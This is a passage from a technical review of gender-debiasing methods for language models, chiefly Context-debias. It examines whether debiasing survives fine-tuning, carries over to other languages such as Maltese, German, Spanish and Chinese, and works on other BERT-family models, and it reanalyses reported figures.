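Kaneko and colleagues offer a different explanation, that models relearn the bias during fine-tuning. Stereotypes may be present in the task's text or in its labels, for instance if annotators decided that "A nurse is walking" implies "A woman is walking". All three training sets had more masculine than feminine words. The imbalance was smallest for the similarity task and largest for inference, and the number of models that became more biased rose in the same order. However, the size of the training sets also rose in that order (5,700, 251,000 and 393,000 examples), so the comparison cannot separate the effect of more biased data from the effect of more data.

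Bias, measured every 500 training steps, rose in both the debiased and the original models. Some rise is to be expected, because a classifier that hasn't yet learned to recognise surgeons cannot recognise male surgeons more often than female ones. But in several cases the debiased model was more biased than the original even early in training, before it had much time to relearn any bias.

Steed, Panda and colleagues (2022) give stronger evidence in *Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need* that task data alone can produce the bias. They replaced RoBERTa's weights with random numbers and trained it on the biographies. This model started with no stereotypes but ended up with much the same gaps between occupations as the pre-trained model, though its accuracy was lower (80.4% compared with 86.3%).

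They also tested SentenceDebias, but not Context-debias. SentenceDebias left the gaps almost unchanged, even at 50 times its normal strength. The classifier was still 1.3 times as likely to recognise a surgeon whose biography used "he" as one whose biography used "she". In a regression, a 10% increase in the share of "she" biographies in an occupation was associated with a 6.5% increase in the ratio of women's to men's true positive rates. Reducing the model's initial bias by about as much as SentenceDebias did for nurses was associated with a change of only 0.5% in that ratio.

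Pre-training still mattered in Steed and colleagues' second task, detecting toxic comments on Wikipedia discussion pages. They deleted every comment that mentioned a given group from the training data. This removed the usual pattern of bias from a model with random initial weights but not from the pre-trained one, which still classed the word "gay" on its own as toxic. Pre-training can evidently supply an association that the task data lack. So debiasing a model before training it on the task could help in principle, even though SentenceDebias achieved little on the biographies.

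### Cases where debiasing did transfer

The main evidence for transfer comes from *On Transferability of Bias Mitigation Effects in Language Model Fine-Tuning* (Jin, Barbieri and colleagues, 2020). They debiased RoBERTa while training it on one dataset, replaced the classifier layer, and fine-tuned the model on a second dataset with no further debiasing. For gender they used adversarial training, which trains a second classifier to detect gender and trains the model to prevent that detection. This method needs gender labels for the training texts but no target list.

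When each stage used half of the biographies, the gap in true positive rates fell from 13.83 to 11.99 points. A model that went through both stages without debiasing had a gap of 12.59 points, so most of the reduction came from the extra training, and the remaining 0.6 points are about the size of the margin of error. Debiasing directly on the second half reduced the gap much more, to 9.61 points.

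Debiasing carried over less well to a new task. Jin and colleagues debiased a model on biographies, then fine-tuned it to identify whom a pronoun refers to. Its performance gap between stereotyped and anti-stereotyped sentences was 9.27 points. This was smaller than the 10.54-point gap of a model trained on biographies without debiasing, but larger than the 8.04-point gap of a model that wasn't trained on biographies.

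Their clearest success was in hate speech detection, where they did use a list. Classifiers often flag harmless sentences because they mention a group, so the researchers penalised reliance on 25 group names such as "Muslim". They debiased a model on posts from the social network Gab, then fine-tuned it on posts from Stormfront, a white supremacist forum. The debiasing still had an effect after this second round of training on different text. On a set of template sentences, the disparity in false alarms between groups was 11.51 with ordinary fine-tuning, 8.26 after training on Gab without debiasing, and 6.86 after training on Gab with debiasing.

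This success fits the coverage explanation, since the bias in this task is attached to group names, which make up the list. Jin and colleagues found that the same penalty did not work for gender in biographies, where the clues are spread over many ordinary words. The tasks also differ in other ways, so the comparison is suggestive at best.

Some results in the same study do not fully fit the relearning explanation. If fine-tuning erases debiasing, freezing the debiased weights and training only the new classifier layer should preserve it. Freezing lowered the false-alarm disparity from 12.23 to 7.82 when the model moved from Stormfront to Gab, but raised the disparity from 6.86 to 8.24 when it moved from Gab to Stormfront. It also made the classifiers less accurate in both cases.

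Kaneko and colleagues object that Jin and colleagues tested gender bias with only one model and two datasets, which does limit the positive finding. But the two groups also debiased in different ways, so both could be right.

### Can a classifier use what remains?

Gender information that survives debiasing causes harm only if a classifier uses it. Orgad, Goldfarb-Tarrant and Belinkov (2022), in *How Gender Debiasing Affects Internal Model Representations, and Why It Matters*, examined when that happens. They debiased the task data instead of the model, fine-tuned RoBERTa on the debiased data, and then retrained only the final layer on the original, biased data.

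The measure of bias for the biographies was the correlation between an occupation's gap in true positive rates between women and men and its share of women. Without debiasing, the correlation was 0.76. Training on equal numbers of women and men in each occupation lowered it to 0.32, but retraining the final layer raised it to 0.70, because the model had kept gender information that the new layer learned to use. Deleting names and gendered words from the training data lowered the correlation only to 0.70, but retraining the final layer left it almost unchanged, at 0.71. Gender was also much harder to extract from that model's representations.

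In the opposite test, Orgad and colleagues left RoBERTa unchanged and trained only a final layer on balanced biographies. The correlation was 0.15. Plenty of gender information was available, but the balanced data made it less useful to the classifier. Bias on the task therefore depends on both the leftover gender information and the bias in the task data. This makes Context-debias's 62% probe accuracy a concern whenever stereotypes help predict the task's labels.

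Steed and colleagues found that balancing the biographies made little difference. They used biographies without pronouns, whereas Orgad and colleagues left the pronouns in, so balancing may mainly stop a classifier from relying on "he" and "she".

How well the amount of gender information left in a model predicts unfair decisions depends on the task. Across the models that Orgad and colleagues trained to resolve pronouns, it explained 82% of the variation in the performance gap between genders. Across their models trained on biographies, it explained only 5% of the variation in the correlation measure of bias, rising to 30% after they retrained the final layer.

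### Do the tests measure the same thing?

A debiasing method can also seem to fail because tests on embeddings and tests on real tasks measure different things. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues (2021) compared WEAT scores for static embeddings with bias in pronoun resolution and hate speech detection. Kaneko and colleagues summarise the correlations as weak or negative.

Kaneko and colleagues found much the same for contextual models. They ranked their 28 original and debiased models by three intrinsic measures and three task measures, and only two of the nine rank correlations between the two sets were statistically significant. For predicting occupations from biographies, the correlations were between −0.20 and −0.02, so choosing the model with the best StereoSet or CrowS-Pairs score would not have helped find the fairest classifier.

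Whether debiasing appears to reduce bias can depend on how a test is scored. In the 2021 paper, Context-debias improved BERT's Net Neutral score on the inference test, but the 2022 study found more bias on the same test. Net Neutral is an average over all sentences, while the later score was the difference between how often the model answers "neutral" for sentences about women and for sentences about men. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model answers "neutral" for 80% of the sentences about women and 82% of those about men, and that debiasing changes these to 90% and 86%. The average improves, but the difference doubles from 2 to 4 percentage points.

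Benchmarks, like word lists, have limited coverage, and two of the same kind can give different results because they contain different stereotypes. Zakizadeh and Pilehvar (2025), in *Blind Men and the Elephant*, compared the gender items of StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs on several models, one of them debiased with Context-debias. StereoSet mostly covers personality traits, and CrowS-Pairs mostly covers behaviour. The correlation between the two was 0.33 at first, 0.45 after the researchers corrected faulty items, and 0.67 after they also balanced the types of stereotype. Because of such inconsistencies, Delobelle and colleagues recommend avoiding measures based on embeddings and testing fairness in the task itself.

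Low correlations don't prove that a model's internal bias is harmless. *The Birth of Bias* (2022) altered the gender bias in the input embeddings of an LSTM, an older type of language model, and its downstream bias changed too. Work on large language models also finds a closer link when people adapt a model by prompting. *Bias after Prompting* (2025) used the same metrics for intrinsic and extrinsic bias and found that biases from pre-training can transfer to prompted tasks. A literature review in *Let's Unlearn Stereotypes Before Decision-Making* (2025) describes weak correlations after fine-tuning but stronger ones for prompting and for tasks such as summarisation. Prompting doesn't change the weights, so task data can't overwrite the effects of debiasing. That fits the relearning explanation, although none of these three papers tested Context-debias.

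### An experiment to separate the explanations

The published studies varied the method, the model and the task, but not the target list. A better experiment would run Context-debias on one model with three target lists of equal length. The first would be the standard list, and the second would contain the words that contribute most to the gender gap of an ordinary biography classifier. The third would contain random words from the biographies that are about as frequent as those on the second list. It is needed as a control because any fine-tuning might change the gap a little.

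For each list, researchers would train classifiers on the original biographies and on balanced ones, freezing the language model in half of the runs. They would also train a probe to detect gender in the classifier's input vector. The explanations predict different results for this experiment.

| Explanation | Result that would support it |
|---|---|
| The task lacks the listed words | The second list narrows the gap most, mainly in biographies that contain its words |
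| Fine-tuning restores the bias | The gap is narrow while the model is frozen and widens when training on the original data can change it |
| Usable gender information remains | The gap persists in the frozen model, and is wider where the probe finds more gender |
| The tests measure different things | SEAT fails to predict the gap, but an intrinsic test with the same occupations and text succeeds |

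The explanations are compatible, so more than one of these results could appear. It would also help to measure bias repeatedly during debiasing. *Context-Aware Counterfactual Data Augmentation for Gender Bias Mitigation in Language Models* (2026) does this for two forms of CDA, fine-tuning BERT and GPT-2 for tasks such as Bias-in-Bios after each pass through the debiasing data.

The experiment would need many more runs than usual. With the spread Tokpo and colleagues report for BERT, detecting a change of 0.01 in the gap would take about 70 runs per condition, or fewer if the conditions shared random starting points and data splits. Jin and colleagues trained on the full set of biographies in about two hours on one consumer graphics card, so a well-equipped university group could run the experiment.

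## Does it carry over to other languages?

Nearly all the word lists and tests so far were in English. Someone who wants to debias a model in another language can translate the lists and run the method on text in that language, or debias a multilingual model with the English lists and hope the effect carries over to the other language. The second option would take much less work for languages with little text and few bias tests.

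### Translating a list

Maltese is a Semitic language with many Romance words, and its nouns, adjectives and verbs change with gender. In *From Measurement to Mitigation*, Galea and Borg (2025) started from a list of gendered word pairs by Zhao and colleagues, whose lists Context-debias also uses. They machine-translated it, and a native-speaking linguist corrected the translation. "Gal" and "chick" both became "tfajla", so they dropped the duplicate. "Brideprice" and "toque" have no Maltese equivalent. The final list had 193 pairs.

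The missing entries probably did little harm, since "brideprice" and "toque" are odd gender words in English too. When Galea and Borg used the translated list for CDA, it changed 17.4% of the sentences in their Maltese text, compared with 18.3% for the original list in their English text. The texts differ, so the comparison is rough, but it doesn't suggest that translation reduced coverage much.

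Grammar was a bigger problem. "He works as a doctor" is "Hu jaħdem bħala tabib" in Maltese. Swapping "hu" for "hi" (she) gives "Hi jaħdem bħala tabib", which is wrong because the verb should now be "taħdem". Galea and Borg checked 200 swapped sentences and found grammatical errors in 25.5% of them. They had too many sentences to correct by hand, so they left the errors in the training data.

CDA still seemed to help. For BERTu, a model trained only on Maltese, the CrowS-Pairs score went from 55.4 to 49.2 (50 is ideal) and the average SEAT score from 0.53 to 0.46. For mBERTu, a multilingual model with extra training on Maltese, SEAT improved by a similar amount, but CrowS-Pairs did not really improve, since it went from 51.2 to 48.8 and these are equally far from 50. The Maltese CrowS-Pairs covers nine kinds of bias, so it is also an indirect test of a gender list. Galea and Borg write that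 CDA lowered both scores for the English models too, but their table shows BERT's SEAT score rising from 0.62 to 0.75.

### Words that change role or meaning

In *Investigating Bias in Multilingual Language Models*, Reusens, Borchert and colleagues (2023) translated English gender lists into French, German and Dutch, then asked native speakers for gendered words that English lacks. Many of the additions are occupations. German, for example, has "Krankenpfleger" for a male nurse and "Krankenpflegerin" for a female one.

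Occupation words that mark gender are fine for CDA and SentenceDebias, but they would be a serious problem for Context-debias, which needs separate lists of attribute words (gendered) and target words (stereotyped). "Nurse" is a typical target word in English, but the German "Krankenpflegerin" (female nurse) is both gendered and stereotyped, so it belongs on both lists. "Maid" causes the same conflict in English, but it is only one entry among hundreds. In German, the conflict would affect most occupations.

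A translated word can also have meanings that the original lacks. Reusens and colleagues tried to leave out ambiguous words, but their Dutch list contains "zijn", which means both "his" and "to be", and their German list contains "sie", which means both "she" and "they". A program that swaps every "zijn" for "haar" (her) will garble many sentences that have nothing to do with gender.

A translated target list has a further weakness, because stereotypes differ between languages. *Examining Gender Bias in Languages with Grammatical Gender* (Zhou, Shi et al., 2019) scored occupations for gender bias in English and Spanish static embeddings. The scores for the two languages had a correlation of 0.45. "Nurse" and "mathematician" leaned the same way in both, but "chef" leaned in opposite directions. *A Heuristic Perspective on Debiasing Language Models* (2026) proposes having a language model generate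 words that suit each culture, instead of translating a list. It provides prompts for English and French and states that the approach should extend easily to other languages.

### Why grammatical gender confuses a gender direction

Every Spanish noun is masculine or feminine, even when it names an object. "Luna" (moon) is feminine, so it appears with "la" and with feminine adjectives, as "mujer" (woman) does. This brings its embedding closer to that of "mujer" than its meaning justifies. A gender direction computed from pairs such as "mujer" and "hombre" (man) therefore reflects grammatical gender as well as ideas about women and men.

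Zhou and colleagues separated the two in Spanish and French. They computed an ordinary gender direction d from pairs of gendered words, as Bolukbasi and colleagues had done. They then took about 3,000 masculine and 3,000 feminine nouns and found the direction g that best told them apart. The cosine between d and g was 0.389, so the directions overlap but are far from identical. If both have length 1,

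d = 0.389 g + 0.921 s

where s is a direction of length 1 at right angles to g. Suppose the word for an object has a component of 0.5 along g and none along s. It will still score 0.389 × 0.5 ≈ 0.19 on the ordinary gender direction, although nobody has a stereotype about it. Zhou and colleagues avoid this by subtracting the grammatical part of d and keeping only s, which they call the semantic gender direction. Most of the objects they plotted lie near zero on it.

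Occupations need a different definition of bias, because "enfermera" (female nurse) ought to be closer to "she" than "enfermero" (male nurse) is. Zhou and colleagues compare how strongly the two forms lean:

bias = | |s(masculine form)| − |s(feminine form)| |

Here s(w) is the association score from WEAT. If "enfermero" leaned towards the male words by 0.10 and "enfermera" towards the female words by 0.25, the bias would be 0.15. Zhou and colleagues plotted Spanish embeddings in which feminine occupation words leaned further from neutral than masculine ones. They then shifted each pair of words along the semantic direction until both were equally far from neutral. This cut the total imbalance from 3.69 to 0.31 in Spanish and from 2.34 to 0.24 in French.

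Grammatical gender can easily hide a stereotype in word embeddings. *Grammatical gender associations outweigh topical gender bias in crosslinguistic word embeddings* (2020) reports WEAT effect sizes of 1.9 for grammatical gender in German and Spanish static embeddings, close to the maximum of 2. The effect sizes for career and family were 0.85 in German and 1.0 in Spanish, and neither was statistically significant. Reducing every word in the training text to its dictionary form removed most of the grammatical effect, but a model that has to read and write ordinary Spanish can't be trained that way.

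The problem also occurs in contextual embeddings. Xiao and Li (2026), in *Estimating Grammatical Gender Directions in Contextual Embeddings under Controlled and Natural Contexts*, collected almost 6,000 nouns for objects in each of Spanish and French, placed them in bland template sentences and in sentences from Wikipedia, and estimated a grammatical gender direction for several BERT-like models. The simplest estimate, the average masculine vector minus the average feminine one, worked best. Removing that direction shrank the gap between masculine and feminine nouns for objects by 93% on average and kept 82% of the gap between pairs such as "actor" and "actriz". The estimator that Zhou and colleagues had used shrank the gap for objects by only 44%.

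These figures must refer to gaps along the semantic gender direction, although one of the paper's formulas suggests otherwise. They can't refer to the direction that Xiao and Li removed, because any gap along it would be exactly zero. The experiment shows that grammar can be partly separated from meaning in contextual models, but it does not test whether separating them makes a debiasing method work better.

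Context-debias has no step that separates grammatical gender from social gender. Its average vector for "ella" (she) would contain grammatical information, and its loss would push "enfermera" (female nurse) away from the whole vector, including the grammatical part. The model needs some of that information to choose between "la" and "el". A Spanish version would probably have to remove the grammatical component from the attribute vectors first, or compare the two forms of each occupation as Zhou and colleagues do.

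### When an English direction can help another language

Debiasing a multilingual model in English avoids translating the list, but it works only if the model represents gender similarly in both languages. For projection methods such as SentenceDebias, a short calculation shows how similar. Let u be the English gender direction and v the direction in the other language, both of length 1, with cosine c between them. A word in the other language has the gender component kv. Subtracting its component along u leaves

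kv − kcu

and the part of this that still lies along v is k(1 − c²). The English direction therefore removes a share c² of the gender component. That is 81% if the cosine is 0.9, but only 25% if it is 0.5 and 4% if it is 0.2. Transfer drops off quickly as the directions diverge.

In *Monolingual and Multilingual Reduction of Gender Bias in Contextualized Representations*, Liang, Dufter and Schütze (2020) tested whether debiasing with English words carries over to Chinese in mBERT, the multilingual version of BERT. (This is a different group from the one that introduced SentenceDebias.) They used DensRay, which finds the direction that best separates masculine words from feminine ones. Their list had only 23 English words of each gender, mostly for relatives. They removed that direction at every layer, then had the model fill the blank in sentences like "___ is a professor" in English and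 Chinese.

The bias measure was the average absolute difference between the log probabilities of "he" and "she". It fell from 1.66 to 1.33 in English and from 1.39 to 1.22 in Chinese. In Chinese, the likelier pronoun was typically about 4 times as probable as the other before debiasing and 3.4 times afterwards. The model also became less likely to put either pronoun in the blank, as their total probability fell from 0.31 to 0.17.

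Liang, Dufter and Schütze conclude that English data can effectively debias Chinese, which seems too strong a claim for a 12% reduction in measured bias. The change of language doesn't explain most of this weak result, because the method achieved little in mBERT even in English, though it cut the same measure from 1.98 to 0.36 in the ordinary English BERT.

Debiasing static embeddings before linking two languages has a similar limit. Zhou and colleagues hard-debiased English vectors and then aligned Spanish and French vectors with them. The imbalance between masculine and feminine occupations hardly changed, falling from 3.69 to 3.57 in Spanish and staying at 2.34 in French, probably because alignment mostly rotates one language's vectors to fit the other's, and a rotation doesn't change the angles between words in the same language. The links between languages did improve, with the gap in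 accuracy between masculine and feminine forms falling from 0.49 to 0.39 in a test of translating English occupations into Spanish.

### Four European languages in mBERT

Reusens and colleagues ran the broadest comparison of list-based methods. They debiased mBERT in English, French, German or Dutch, then tested each version in all four languages on a translated part of CrowS-Pairs covering gender, race and religion. Their main measure was the distance of the CrowS-Pairs score from the ideal of 50, averaged over the three kinds of bias.

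SentenceDebias did best, reducing this distance by 13% on average, including cases where the debiasing and test languages were the same. When English was the debiasing language, the distance fell from 11.11 to 10.00 in French, from 9.33 to 6.57 in German and from 17.66 to 15.14 in Dutch, a combined drop of about 17%. In English itself, it rose from 6.11 to 7.78.

The results for gender alone are more relevant here. The table shows the percentage of cases in which the model preferred the more stereotyped sentence after debiasing in English.

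| Test language | No debiasing | SentenceDebias | CDA |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 49.2 | 49.2 | 50.8 |
| French | 50.8 | 50.0 | 59.7 |
| German | 60.9 | 51.7 | 53.3 |
| Dutch | 56.3 | 49.6 | 56.6 |

mBERT had little measurable gender bias in English or French to begin with. In German and Dutch, where it had more, SentenceDebias with an English list removed nearly all of it. CDA worked in German, did nothing in Dutch and made French much worse.

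For SentenceDebias in mBERT, translated word lists also seem to offer no clear advantage over the English one. When Reusens and colleagues ran SentenceDebias in the language of the test, the gender scores were 46.7 in French, 50.0 in German and 47.1 in Dutch. The English list got closer to 50 in French and Dutch, but the differences are too small to rank the lists.

Reusens and colleagues attribute the rise in English to overcompensation, meaning that debiasing can make a model with little bias rate the less stereotyped sentence as more likely. The detailed results for SentenceDebias don't fit this explanation, because the English scores for gender, race and religion, averaged over the samples, were all as close to 50 as before, or slightly closer. The rise appears only because the main score takes the distance from 50 within each small sample before averaging. It amounts to a net change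 of six sentence pairs out of 360.

### Larger reductions in XLM-RoBERTa

In *Bias Beyond English*, Zhou and Lu (2025) tested less closely related languages. They debiased XLM-RoBERTa, another multilingual model, with English Wikipedia articles and English word lists. For testing, they machine-translated 1,042 CrowS-Pairs items on gender, race, nationality and religion. The table shows how much each method reduced the paper's bias score.

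| Test language | SentenceDebias | CDA |
|---|---|---|
| English | 22.4% | 12.7% |
| Chinese | 38.0% | 5.3% |
| Russian | 23.9% | 6.3% |
| Thai | 34.3% | 3.9% |
| Indonesian | 22.9% | 5.1% |

CDA has its largest effect in English and at most half that effect in the other languages, as one would expect from training on English text. SentenceDebias, however, has its largest effects in Chinese and Thai. Zhou and Lu suggest that the languages share a bias subspace, a set of directions that represent bias in all of them. A shared subspace could explain equal reductions across languages, but a direction estimated from English should still fit English at least as well as Chinese. The larger effect in Chinese suggests that the SentenceDebias projection also shrinks differences unrelated to stereotypes.

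Zhou and Lu's score makes this hard to rule out. It averages the size of the gap between the log-likelihoods of the two sentences in each pair, whichever sentence the model prefers. The usual score counts how often the model prefers the stereotyped sentence. If a model prefers the stereotype in every pair and debiasing shrinks every gap by a quarter, Zhou and Lu's score improves by about 25%, while the usual score stays at 100.

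A model can also get a low score on Zhou and Lu's bias measure because it handles the language poorly. The language model Qwen 2.5 scored 13.0 in Thai and 26.4 in Chinese, where lower means less bias. Zhou and Lu attribute the low Thai score to what they regard as the model's poor grasp of Thai. Debiasing could lower the score in the same way if it damages the model, so the reductions of 38% and 34% are weaker evidence of transfer than they seem.

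### Aligning the languages first

If poorly matched directions are the obstacle, bringing the languages' vectors closer together should improve transfer. *Debiasing Multilingual LLMs in Cross-lingual Latent Space* (Peng, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested this on Aya Expanse 8B, a multilingual large language model. The researchers first plotted the model's vectors for 100 sentences in four languages and found that the sentences clustered by language, even when they were translations of each other.

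Peng and colleagues then trained an autoencoder, a network that compresses a vector and reconstructs it from the compressed version. All four languages shared one encoder, and each had its own decoder. The training data were translated sentences from TED talks. The network had to reconstruct both the vector of an English sentence and the vector of, say, its German translation from the compressed English vector. This trained the encoder to give translations similar compressed vectors. They removed the gender, race and religion directions in this aligned space, then decoded the result.

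The table shows the average distance from 50 on Reusens and colleagues' test sentences, with English as the debiasing language. INLP is the projection method that repeatedly finds and removes a bias direction.

| Test language | No debiasing | SentenceDebias, original space | SentenceDebias, aligned space | INLP, original space | INLP, aligned space |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 14.17 | 11.39 | 10.00 | 13.61 | 7.50 |
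| French | 16.94 | 16.11 | 9.44 | 15.28 | 10.56 |
| German | 11.39 | 11.67 | 6.94 | 13.33 | 6.67 |
| Dutch | 16.10 | 16.11 | 7.78 | 16.67 | 5.83 |

In the original space, SentenceDebias helped in English but hardly at all in the other languages. In the aligned space, it roughly halved the distance in French and Dutch and did almost as well in German. Alignment added only 1.4 points to the gain in English but 4.7 to 8.3 in the other languages, as expected if alignment improves transfer.

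INLP fits this explanation less well, because alignment improved it by 6.1 points in English too, where there is no language gap to close. Part of the benefit may come from compressing each vector to 128 numbers, which discards information even without debiasing. Peng and colleagues don't report a control that passes the vectors through the autoencoder without removing anything. They found only small changes in performance on three English tasks, so the compression did not badly damage the model, at least in English.

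### Fine-tuning in English

Methods that train weights don't depend on a single shared direction, but they can disturb how a model handles languages missing from the training text. *Sustainable Modular Debiasing of Language Models* (Lauscher, Lüken and Glavaš, 2021) introduces ADELE, which is meant to limit this. It adds small networks called adapters to each layer and trains only those, leaving the original weights unchanged. Each adapter compresses a vector of 768 numbers to 48, then expands it again.

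Lauscher and colleagues trained the adapters in mBERT by CDA, with 193 pairs of English words and about 105 million sentences. They report that the debiasing transferred to German, Spanish, Italian, Croatian, Russian and Turkish without any debiasing data in those languages. They tested all six with a translation of WEAT's comparison of science and art words. This test represents gender with close translations of words that CDA had swapped, such as "man" and "girl". It therefore tests transfer between languages, but hardly tests transfer to new kinds of gender word.

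Galea and Borg cite Bartl and colleagues (2020), who fine-tuned BERT models on gender-swapped text and found that this reduced bias in English but worked less well in German. They attribute the difference to German's more complex word forms.

Freezing the original weights doesn't guarantee that a model keeps its abilities, because the adapters still change its output. In *Cross-Lingual Transfer of Debiasing and Detoxification in Multilingual LLMs*, Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández (2024) also trained adapters for four instruction-tuned models with 8 or 9 billion parameters. They used curated English text instead of a word list. One dataset had 95,000 sentences edited to counter bias, and another had 1,100 prompts, each with a preferred and a rejected answer.

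Training on the edited sentences reduced bias in other languages in nearly all cases on three benchmarks. But the models became much worse at answering questions, wrote less varied text and more often replied in the wrong language. The smaller dataset reduced bias on every benchmark only in the two Aya models, where it also made the text less fluent. Neplenbroek and colleagues recommend debiasing a model in the language people will use it in, especially if the model saw little of that language in training. Their evidence that the amount of training data matters comes mainly from experiments on toxic language. For bias, they found a significant correlation in only one model.

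*Open-DeBias* (2025) reports better results for adapters trained on English multiple-choice questions about stereotypes. On Korean translations of the gender questions, XLM-RoBERTa's accuracy rose from 31% to 100% when the text did not contain the answer, and from 69% to 82% when it did. The baseline model had not been trained on such questions, so part of the gain must come from learning how the test works.

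### Why the results disagree

The studies differ in almost every respect that could matter. In the table, methods that "project" leave the model's weights alone.

| Study | Model | How the methods act | Main test of bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liang, Dufter and Schütze | mBERT | DensRay projects | Gap between "he" and "she" in occupation sentences |
| Lauscher and colleagues | mBERT | ADELE trains added weights | Translated WEAT |
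| Reusens and colleagues | mBERT | SentenceDebias, INLP and DensRay project; CDA and dropout change weights | How often the model prefers the stereotype |
| Zhou and Lu | XLM-RoBERTa | SentenceDebias projects; CDA and dropout change weights | Size of the likelihood gap |
| Peng and colleagues | Aya Expanse 8B | SentenceDebias and INLP project | How often the model prefers the stereotype |
| Neplenbroek and colleagues | Four large language models | Fine-tuning trains added weights | Three translated benchmarks |

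Three of these studies test SentenceDebias, with results ranging from almost no transfer to a reduction of 38%. The models may align languages to different degrees, which would affect how well a direction found in English fits other languages. But the study that found the 38% reduction is also the one that measures the size of the gap, so it is unclear how much of the difference is due to the model and how much to the score.

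Small samples also make the results hard to interpret. Reusens and colleagues used three samples of 40 sentence pairs for each kind of bias, and Peng and colleagues reused them. A model with no overall preference will rarely choose the stereotype in exactly 20 of 40 pairs, and its score will differ from 50 by about 6.3 points on average by chance. mBERT's starting score of 6.11 in English is therefore typical of an unbiased model, and no method could have improved on it reliably.

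If Peng and colleagues also took the distance within each sample, their best scores, such as 5.83 and 7.78, are about as low as this test can go. A fair model would get such a score, but so would a model that could no longer distinguish the two sentences.

The stereotypes are mostly American, since the tests are largely translations of English benchmarks. They can miss local stereotypes and include foreign ones that the model never learned. Translation also changes names. One English item compares "Greg" with "Cynthia" as a successful marijuana entrepreneur, while the German version has "Gregor" and "Magdalena" and the Dutch one "Julian" and "Fleur". Peng and colleagues compare the probabilities of whole sentences, so a rare name can make a sentence less likely regardless of the stereotype.

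### What this means for Context-debias

None of these studies tested Context-debias across languages. Peng and colleagues cite it but use only SentenceDebias and INLP. The favourable results for projection methods don't necessarily apply to Context-debias, because it changes the model's weights. CDA also changes weights, and its transfer was weaker in XLM-RoBERTa and erratic in mBERT.

Context-debias also has a particular weakness in multilingual models, because its regulariser covers only sentences that contain attribute words. If the word lists are in English, almost all text in other languages would be unprotected. A loss of language ability like the one Yang and colleagues found in BERT-large is plausible in French or Thai, and an English benchmark would not detect it.

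One remedy would be to add ordinary sentences from each language to the regulariser, which needs no translated word list. Researchers could then debias with the English lists and measure both bias and language ability in the other languages. Repeating the test with translated lists would show whether translation is worth the effort.

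## Does it work on other models and for other kinds of bias?

Context-debias doesn't always carry over from one English model to another, even when the word lists stay the same. Kaneko and Bollegala tested it on the related models BERT, ALBERT, RoBERTa, DistilBERT and ELECTRA (the small version). RoBERTa has nearly the same design as BERT but more pre-training, DistilBERT is a compressed BERT with six layers, and ELECTRA was trained to spot words that another model had replaced.

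### The same lists on five models

The table shows the variant that Kaneko and Bollegala recommend. Each SEAT column gives the effect size before and after debiasing, and "random roles" is the control run that assigned the listed words to roles at random.

| Model | SEAT-6 | SEAT-7 | SEAT-8 | Task average, original | Task average, debiased | Task average, random roles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
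| BERT | 1.04 → 0.68 | 0.18 → −0.09 | 0.81 → 0.60 | 75.8 | 74.9 | 75.9 |
| RoBERTa | 1.21 → 0.51 | 1.34 → 0.15 | 1.01 → 0.02 | 80.6 | 68.7 | 66.5 |
| ALBERT | 0.30 → 0.16 | 0.48 → 0.02 | 1.12 → 0.18 | 79.2 | 67.5 | 66.7 |
| DistilBERT | 1.26 → 0.70 | 0.31 → −0.83 | 0.74 → −0.66 | 70.9 | 71.5 | 71.6 |
| ELECTRA | 0.16 → 0.33 | 0.46 → 0.10 | 0.04 → 0.15 | 72.0 | 73.6 | 72.6 |

RoBERTa and ALBERT improved most on SEAT, but their task scores also fell most. RoBERTa's accuracy at telling positive film reviews from negative ones fell from 93.8% to 78.1%, and its accuracy on a small inference task fell from 71.8% to 53.8%, close to guessing. RoBERTa's average understates the damage because it includes WNLI, a tiny pronoun task on which the model scored 56.3 both before and after debiasing. Without WNLI, the average drops from 86.7 to 71.8. WNLI also accounts for ELECTRA's apparent gain, since ELECTRA's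 average on the other four tasks fell slightly.

The choice of words does not explain the damage, because random roles hurt RoBERTa and ALBERT just as much. The choice of layers does not explain it either, because all six variants left RoBERTa between 66.6 and 69.3. Kaneko and Bollegala suspect that these two models are more sensitive to fine-tuning and lose what they learned in pre-training.

That can't be the whole explanation, because the regulariser starts at zero and so can't start any change in the model. The initial change must come from the orthogonality penalty. If a model's word vectors share a large common component, their inner products are large regardless of which roles the words are given, and the penalty will remove that component. This would also hurt the model if the roles were assigned at random. Kaneko and Bollegala report one learning rate and one pair of loss weights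 for all five models, so gentler settings might have avoided the harm to RoBERTa.

The control run suggests that the low SEAT scores are not a side effect of a damaged model. With random roles, both models did about as badly on the tasks, but RoBERTa's SEAT-6 score was 1.39 and ALBERT's SEAT-8 score was 1.08.

In the plots of how much gender information each target word carries, DistilBERT and ELECTRA resembled BERT, with the words moving towards zero as a group. ALBERT's words clustered around zero, which Kaneko and Bollegala call over-debiasing. RoBERTa's spread out between zero and about one, which they call under-debiasing. ALBERT and RoBERTa both lost about 12 points on the task scores, so those scores can't distinguish too much debiasing from too little, although Kaneko and Bollegala say they confirm the diagnosis. RoBERTa's average SEAT score also fell more than any other model's,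 which is unexpected if the model is under-debiased.

The DistilBERT results show a problem with counting significant biases. The count fell from two to one, but the average effect size hardly changed because two associations reversed direction. The significance test evidently detects only bias in the stereotyped direction, so a score of −0.83 is not counted as bias.

### Later tests of the released models

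Zakizadeh and Pilehvar included two of Kaneko and Bollegala's published debiased models in their comparison of benchmarks. The balanced scores give equal weight to stereotypes about traits, beliefs, behaviour and appearance, and the ideal score is 50.

| Model | CrowS-Pairs | StereoSet | CrowS-Pairs, balanced | StereoSet, balanced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 56.0 | 62.2 | 60.9 | 61.0 |
| BERT, Context-debias | 57.4 | 56.6 | 58.4 | 54.4 |
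| RoBERTa | 60.3 | 69.2 | 70.0 | 66.5 |
| RoBERTa, Context-debias | 56.5 | 68.5 | 60.8 | 66.9 |

After Context-debias, BERT's bias fell on the unbalanced StereoSet but rose on the unbalanced CrowS-Pairs, though only by about three sentence pairs. It fell on both benchmarks once they were balanced. RoBERTa's results still conflict after balancing. Its CrowS-Pairs score improved a good deal, but its StereoSet score showed almost no improvement, even though RoBERTa improved more than any other model on SEAT. CDA brought RoBERTa's balanced scores to 50.0 and 53.0, so its bias on StereoSet can be reduced.

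### Small models as a cheap test bed

All of these experiments start from a model that has already been pre-trained. Debiasing during pre-training is harder to study because pre-training a BERT-like model once takes more than 500 GPU-hours. In *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs*, Trhlik, Caines and Buttery (2026) looked for a substitute that needs less compute. BabyLMs are models trained on about 100 million words, roughly what a 13-year-old has heard, and the one they chose takes about 30 GPU-hours to train.

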